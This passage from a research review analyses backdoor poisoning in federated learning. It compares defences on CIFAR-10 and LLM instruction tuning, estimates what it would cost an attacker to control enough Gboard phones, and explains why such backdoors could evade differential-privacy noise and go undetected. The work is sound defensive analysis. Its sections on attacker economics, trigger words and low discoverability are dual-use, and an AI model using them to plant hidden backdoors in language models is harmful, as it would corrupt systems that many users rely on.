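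A single distance also leaves out the direction of the deviation. Two attacks with equal $\delta$ can respond very differently to fine-tuning if the benign loss is flat along one deviation and strongly curved along the other. Because $\delta$ describes one round, it does not capture small deviations that accumulate over many rounds.

### What "undefeated" means

Fenaux and colleagues call the combinations with Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics "undefeated", meaning that attack success stayed below 50%. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, 35.51% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. That is about ten times the 3% to 4% rate for most older attacks, which is probably close to the rate for a model without a backdoor. An attacker who can try a trigger on several different images would not need a 50% success rate.

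The claim that the gap closes also remains a conjecture, because the experiments show only that particular attacks failed. The tests of the combinations rely on a proposition that the best attack against a filter is also the best attack against the filter with fine-tuning. The argument for this proposition assumes that the attacker should always make $\delta$ as large as the filter allows. If direction also matters, an attack tuned to the filter may not be the strongest one against the combination. The researchers also designed attacks on 13 defences but ran only seven. They expect the other six to succeed because those defences rest on similar principles.

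A server cannot measure attack success because it does not know the trigger, so it needs another way to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues recommend stopping at whichever of 100 passes over the data gives the highest benign accuracy. In all twelve cases they examined, that pass was also the most accurate of those with attack success below 50%. But this is true whenever attack success at the most accurate pass is below 50%, so the comparison does not show that the backdoor is weakest there.

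Fine-tuning requires clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The experiments used 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data, while each client had 2,400 images on average. Using more clean data helped only a little. A server could get clean data from a trusted client, volunteers or public sources. Such data is easy to get for everyday photographs and harder to get for private messages.

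Secure aggregation also makes Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics harder to use, because they all compare individual updates. Clipping is easier to combine with it, because clients can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they respected the limit without revealing their updates. Fenaux and colleagues describe such proofs as efficient, though in 2019 they were still a research problem. However, clipping with fine-tuning is one of the combinations that failed.

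The claim of "minimal degradation to benign accuracy" is hard to check because the main comparison has no run without an attack. The undefended model reached 83.02% accuracy with one compromised client. Clipping reached 87.93% under attack, so the attack probably lowers undefended accuracy by about 5 points. If a model trained without an attack would score close to 87.93%, FLAME with fine-tuning loses about 13 points, Krum about 12 and Multi-Metrics about 8.

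Fine-tuning accounts for only part of the accuracy loss. With eight compromised clients, it lowered accuracy from 80.06% to 74.86% under FLAME and from 79.90% to 76.03% under Krum, but raised it from 78.61% to 79.56% under Multi-Metrics. The rest of the loss comes from the filters or the attack, and only runs without an attack could separate the two.

### DROP and the cost without an attack

*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) tests every defence with and without an attack, so its results show directly how much accuracy each defence loses. The DROP defence first sorts the updates into two clusters and treats one as suspicious. It also keeps a penalty score for each client and excludes clients whose updates land in the suspicious cluster too often. Finally, it uses *knowledge distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of others. The server trains a new copy of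 the model to imitate the average output of the accepted clients' models on synthetic images. A generator makes these images, starting from a clean dataset no larger than a typical client's. A lighter version, DROPlet, leaves out the distillation.

The defence uses penalty scores because random selection can give the attackers a majority in a single round, which would make the malicious cluster the larger one. With 40% of clients compromised and 20 selected, Syros and colleagues estimate that this happens in about a third of rounds, but their derivation mistakes an upper bound for a lower one. The binomial distribution they assume gives about 13% for a strict majority, or 24% if ties count. Even at 13%, a single filter would fail often enough to matter.

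In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 50 clients had identically distributed data, and the server selected half of them each round. A fifth of the clients were compromised. They added a trigger to images of one class and labelled those images as another class. The poisoned images amounted to 1.25% of the clean ones. The table also includes FLIP, in which clients reconstruct likely triggers and train on images that contain them, using the correct labels.

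| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Cost in points | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.56% | – | 87.55% | 85.5% |
| Median | 87.07% | 0.49 | 87.48% | 95.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 85.66% | 1.90 | 85.96% | 86.0% |
| FLAME | 85.12% | 2.44 | 84.86% | 88.7% |
| FLIP | 81.25% | 6.31 | 83.09% | 53.4% |
| DROPlet | 87.33% | 0.23 | 87.49% | 91.3% |
| DROP | 76.07% | 11.49 | 76.05% | 1.3% |

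The attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 0.01 points, while the only defence that stopped it lowered accuracy by 11.49 points. An operator who looked only at benign accuracy would therefore prefer the backdoored model. FLIP may reduce accuracy by more than the table shows, because it rejects inputs that the model classifies with low confidence, and Syros and colleagues point out that its accuracy figure excludes benign images rejected by mistake.

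DROPlet loses little accuracy, which shows that distillation causes nearly all of DROP's loss. With twice as much poison, DROPlet alone held attack success to 0.1%, with 87.05% accuracy. The heavier poisoning evidently made the malicious updates easier to separate. This agrees with *Hammer and Anvil*, since the filter stopped the stronger attack and only the repair step stopped the weaker one. But heavier poisoning does not always make an attack easy to detect. A stealthier attack called Chameleon still reached 99.9% success against DROPlet at the higher poisoning rate.

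The accuracy lost with DROP also depends on how the clients train. Syros and colleagues tried ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of local passes over the data. DROP held attack success to 5.5% or less in all of them, but accuracy varied from 62.61% to 80.50%. This was 7.5 to 20.4 points lower than in an attacked, undefended model trained the same way. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, DROP lost no accuracy (89.32% against 89.01% without a defence). This fits the explanation that distillation causes the loss, since synthetic images are probably a better substitute for simple characters than for photographs.

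On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, DROP still lowered benign accuracy but no longer protected against the backdoor. At $\alpha = 1$, benign accuracy was 69.28%, compared with 86.30% for the undefended model, and attack success was 88.7%, compared with 94.7%. Even at $\alpha = 100$, where clients' data differ only slightly, attack success was 80.6%. On EMNIST, however, DROP held attack success to 16.5% at $\alpha = 1$.

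On the heterogeneous photographs, FLAME had lower attack success, 0.4% at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.0% at $\alpha = 10$, but accuracy fell to 59.43% and 10.00%. A model that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is also right 10% of the time, and has zero attack success unless that label is the attacker's. Syros and colleagues blame over-aggressive clipping for FLAME's failures to converge. *FL-CLEANER* reports a similar collapse on heterogeneous MNIST, where FLAME reached 0.0% attack success at 9.8% accuracy against a split trigger, and attributes it to FLAME blocking too many benign clients. The attack alone reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 21.2% in that experiment, so FLAME did not cause the whole loss. But FLAME worked well on EMNIST with identically distributed data, where it limited the weaker attack's success to 5.0% and lowered accuracy by only about one point.

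### FedBAP and training against the trigger

*FedBAP* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes how clients train instead of filtering their updates. Each client searches for the smallest patch that switches the global model's prediction to a particular class, since a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. The server averages the clients' estimates of the patch's shape and position. Clients then fill the patch with a pattern that strongly disturbs the model's internal representation, and train on the altered images with their correct labels. The server strengthens this extra training when its effect fades.

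FedBAP targets the flat directions of the benign loss, in which a backdoor barely raises that loss. Benign clients train on correctly labelled images with a patch similar to the trigger, so their loss rises if the model reacts to the trigger. In the quadratic example, this increases the benign curvature $h$ in the direction the attacker needs.

The experiments used 100 clients, ten of them compromised and ten selected per round, and the defence started in round 100 of 200. BadNets is a basic attack with a fixed patch. LP poisons only the layers that matter most for the backdoor, and A3FL adapts its trigger to the model. Attack success, averaged over the last 20 rounds, and benign accuracy were:

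| Dataset and attack | Attack success, plain averaging | Benign accuracy, plain averaging | Attack success, FedBAP | Benign accuracy, FedBAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 97.88% | 85.77% | 1.55% | 89.98% |
| CIFAR-10, LP | 91.29% | 75.03% | 2.26% | 78.64% |
| CIFAR-10, A3FL | 100.00% | 86.18% | 2.40% | 89.29% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 98.50% | 59.39% | 0.58% | 63.12% |

FedBAP appears to raise accuracy, to 3 to 4 points above plain averaging. Yan and colleagues say that the altered images act as robust training and improve generalisation. Their own tests of reduced versions support this. Without the strength adjustment, FedBAP reached 89.5% accuracy while attack success stayed at 97.28%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore comes from the extra training, not from removing the backdoor. Comparing FedBAP with plain averaging that gives clients the same amount of extra training,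 with no attacker present, would show whether the defence itself lowers accuracy.

When 40% of clients used A3FL, the backdoor returned if the server adjusted the strength in small steps, and accuracy fell noticeably if the steps were too large. For the experiments with more attackers, Yan and colleagues chose a larger step for LP than for BadNets and a still larger one for A3FL. The operator of a real server would not know which attack was being used, and so would have to risk either leaving the backdoor in place or losing accuracy.

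None of the three attackers knew about FedBAP, so the 1.55% is not comparable with the 13.66% that FLAME and fine-tuning achieved against an attacker who knew the filter and saw every benign update. The search for a small patch also gives no obvious protection against semantic backdoors, which use no patch. However, FedBAP needs no clean data on the server. The server only averages what the clients send, so FedBAP should be easier to combine with secure aggregation than Krum or FLAME.

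### Why Krum's cost varies so much

Krum and Multi-Krum appear in all three of these papers, with very different results on CIFAR-10:

| Study | Clients and data | Rule | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syros and colleagues, no attack | 50, identically distributed | Multi-Krum | 85.66% | 87.56% |
| Syros and colleagues, attacked | 50, $\alpha = 1$ | Multi-Krum | 82.74% | 86.30% |
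| Fenaux and colleagues, one attacker | 20, identically distributed | Krum | 78.85% | 83.02% |
| Yan and colleagues, BadNets | 100, heterogeneous | Multi-Krum | 78.84% | 85.77% |
| Yan and colleagues, BadNets | 100, heterogeneous | Krum | 44.00% | 85.77% |

The last two rows differ only in how many updates the server keeps. Averaging several instead of applying one raised accuracy by almost 35 points. An experiment labelled "Krum" that actually uses Multi-Krum will therefore show a much smaller loss of accuracy.

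The amount and mix of data behind each update also matter. In the experiment by Fenaux and colleagues, the chosen update came from about 2,400 images with all ten classes in similar proportions. With 100 clients, it came from about 500 images on average, with some classes over-represented. The global model then moves towards a different client's data in each round. Yan and colleagues measure how uneven the data were on a scale where 1.0 means identical distributions, unlike the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$, so this is hard to compare with other studies.

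The apparent accuracy loss from a defence can also depend on the attack. With the same network and dataset, Krum's accuracy was 44.00% under BadNets and 64.37% under LP, although plain averaging did worse under LP than under BadNets. The loss also depends on the baseline. Fenaux and colleagues measured a loss for Krum of about 4 points relative to the attacked model without a defence, but 9 points relative to the 87.93% that clipping achieved with the same number of attackers.

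## What is known about deployed federated systems

The defence experiments used 20 to 100 clients, with the attacker controlling 5% to 40% of them. Google's figures for its phone keyboard, Gboard, are very different. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes small language models that suggest the next word or rank candidate words, each trained on phones in one language and region. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds figures for a Japanese model. The table compares some of these figures with Lian and colleagues' laboratory set-up. The client numbers for Gboard are estimates, except those for the Japanese model, which count phones that were available at some point during training.

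| Setting | Clients | Selected per round | Share selected | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' experiments | 100 | 10 | 10% | 200 |
| Gboard, Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 6,500 | 0.78% | 530 |
| Gboard, English (UK) | 2.38 million | 6,500 | 0.27% | 980 |
| Gboard, Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 6,500 | 0.04% | 3,600 |
| Gboard, Japanese | 35.5 million | 6,500 | 0.02% | 3,000 |

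Some phones take part more often than others. A phone can take part only while it is charging and on an unmetered network, and for the 2023 models a timer excluded it for two to six days after it took part. Only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million Japanese phones contributed, and the server was more likely to pick those that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could therefore increase its share of contributing phones by keeping its devices always available. If all of them took part, their share of contributing phones would be about four times their share of available phones.

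Deployed systems also differ in whether the server can see individual updates. In 2023, Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, for only two of their models, and it slowed training noticeably. All their models used clipping and noise, which provide *differential privacy*, a guarantee that one device's data can change the trained model only slightly.

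### From a compromised share to clients per round

Suppose an attacker controls 0.01% of the 2.38 million phones behind the British English model, which is 238 phones. With uniform selection, the expected number in a round is

$$6{,}500 \times 0.0001 = 0.65,$$

and about 52% of rounds include none. Over 980 rounds, the 238 phones take part about 637 times in total, or 2.7 times each. If the attacker controls 0.1%, the expected number is 6.5, and only about one round in 665 includes no compromised phone.

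Xu and colleagues settled on a clipping length of 5 for this model, so each time a phone appears, it can move the average by at most 5/6,500, or 0.00077. If all 637 updates point the same way, they add up to 0.49. In any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 35 on the sum of the updates, or 0.0054 on the average. Even if the noise were drawn independently in each round, it would typically add up to only 0.0054 × √980 = 0.17 over 980 rounds. Gboard's method adds noise to the running total of the updates, so the noise accumulates less than that.

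The noise would therefore not hide a persistent push of this size. Whether the push would plant a backdoor depends on the server's learning rate, how strongly benign training counteracts it, and how sensitive the targeted inputs are to the change. The formal privacy guarantee helps little because it covers a single device. Under the measure that Xu and colleagues use, the guarantee weakens with the square of the number of colluders, so 238 colluding phones would weaken it by a factor of about 57,000.

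### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that most research assumes far too many compromised clients. Two of the four authors worked at Google. Earlier studies of untargeted poisoning typically compromised 20% to 50% of 50 to 100 clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to compromise 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from measurements of real attacks.

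The argument that a model-poisoning attacker would control only a small share of devices is mainly economic. The attacker has to buy or hijack devices, evade malware checks and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone who could do this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of devices, but would probably control the server too.

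The argument is strong for a billion phones but weaker for a model that serves one language in one country. At an estimated price of about $25 per device, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. In the British user population, 0.01% is 238 phones, which would cost about $6,000, and 0.1% is 2,380 phones, which would cost about $60,000. Staff and evasion would add to these costs, but a limit set as a percentage of all users clearly does not carry over to a small population.

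Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks at these shares. They simulated 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, with 25 or 50 clients per round. Under plain averaging, the accuracies given in their introduction are:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
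| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's results section instead reports accuracy losses on FEMNIST of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, so the FEMNIST row is uncertain. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by no more than about one point at these shares of malicious clients. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

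They conclude that even plain averaging converges with high accuracy in production, because many rounds include no compromised client. That reasoning depends on rounds having few clients. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, a FEMNIST round of 50 clients has about a 1 in 200 chance of including one, whereas a Gboard round of 6,500 would have about a 1 in 2 chance.

Their measure also makes plain averaging look better than it is. They record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so if an enlarged update ruins the model in round 200, the accuracy reached before then still counts. The results with clipping are more relevant to Gboard and less affected by this problem, since no single clipped update can ruin the model.

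These experiments all tested untargeted attacks, so they do not show whether a backdoor would succeed. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although it does almost nothing as an untargeted attack. A successful backdoor would also lower accuracy by less than one point, so a loss that small does not rule one out. CollaPois had some effect with 0.1% of clients compromised, but in populations of only a few thousand clients.

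### Moving the training to the server

In Google's newer system, which Daly and colleagues report is already in production, phones upload encrypted training examples instead of model updates. The servers train on them inside *trusted execution environments*, protected hardware that lets only approved programs decrypt the data. Since a compromised phone no longer computes an update, the attacker cannot enlarge one and can only poison the training data.

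The new system also removes the advantage that devices gained from being constantly available. For the Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads before training and used them evenly, about 1.1 times each over 3,000 rounds. However, the operator cannot read the uploaded examples, so any check for poisoned data would have to run inside the protected program.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

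Phones can't yet train large language models through federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reported that practical systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters. By 2026, Google had used its new system for models of up to 10 million parameters.

Institutions with their own computing centres can run federated training on large language models. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes three US nuclear-security laboratories that tested federated training of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on recent scientific papers. The laboratories have since used the same set-up on proprietary data. In a second project, four supercomputers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions, and each site had different kinds of task. The global model's test loss fell from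 1.39 to 0.37 in eight rounds, and it did better than every site's local model. Federated fine-tuning can evidently converge well even when the clients' data differ a lot.

Averaging does little to dilute a poisoned update when only three or four sites take part, because with equal weights one compromised site contributes a third or a quarter of every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning between institutions impractical because participants are under contract and have professionals maintain their software. These safeguards protect less against poisoned text that an honest site has downloaded from elsewhere.

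Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied this case. Ten clients followed the training procedure honestly, but an attacker had slipped poisoned examples into their data. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, for 100 rounds on question-answering datasets. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a set of meaningless letter strings. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the results were:

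| Dataset and trigger | Vicuna accuracy | Vicuna attack success | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 2 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, "Firstly" | 47.35% | 94.46% | 45.72% | 99.51% |
| TriviaQA, letter strings | 46.79% | 95.10% | 44.40% | 98.21% |
| SimpleQuestions, "Firstly" | 30.49% | 98.47% | 30.19% | 95.16% |
| SimpleQuestions, letter strings | 30.87% | 98.06% | 29.95% | 92.79% |

The table has no results for an unpoisoned model, so it does not show how much the backdoor reduced accuracy. But Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy declined only marginally as they raised the poisoned share.

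Attack success depended strongly on how the poison was distributed among clients. Poisoning 2% of the data gave more than 70% attack success when every client had a little. With the poisoning rate fixed at 10%, attack success was below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four were. If the 10% refers to each affected client's own data, four clients hold poison equal to 4% of all the data, yet this worked no better than 2% spread evenly. The mixed loss does not predict this, because it depends only on the total share of poisoned data. Local training may explain it. If every client has some poisoned examples, every client can learn the backdoor before averaging, and no clean updates dilute it.

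In the paper's experiments, Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept attack success close to zero and lowered accuracy by 1% to 2% on average, as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. Both failed once affected clients were the majority. Krum probably lowered accuracy so little because the data were identically distributed. These results are more favourable than the paper's abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

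*ProtegoFed* (2026) also found backdoor behaviour in federated instruction tuning once about 2% of samples were poisoned, and the effect was pronounced at around 10%. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that backdoored question-answering models answered nearly as well as unattacked ones, but the attacker in that study is the server, so the result is only weak evidence about colluding clients. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still described the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

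### The record of incidents

A general web search in October 2026 returned papers and surveys, but no named case of a backdoor in a deployed federated system. The search did not cover news archives or incident databases, so a documented case may exist. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, presents examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. These examples draw on documented incidents, academic research or industry reports, so a "case study" in the paper may not be an actual attack.

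The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. Google compares new keyboard models with old ones by measures such as typing speed and how often people change a suggested word. A backdoor that completes one rare sentence with a brand name would hardly affect either. A small loss of accuracy would also be hard to notice. The next-word models that Xu and colleagues released were 0.11% to 12.49% more accurate than the models they replaced, so a backdoor that lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percent could look like a slightly smaller improvement.

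If ten deployed models had backdoors and each had an independent 5% chance of public discovery, the chance of hearing about none of them would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The real probability of discovery is unknown, but an attacker would want to keep it low.

Even if a user reported a strange completion, the operator would have to distinguish an attack from an ordinary error in the training data. Secure aggregation would also prevent the operator from tracing the behaviour to particular clients. In Google's newer system, the operator can see which uploads each round used but not what they contained.
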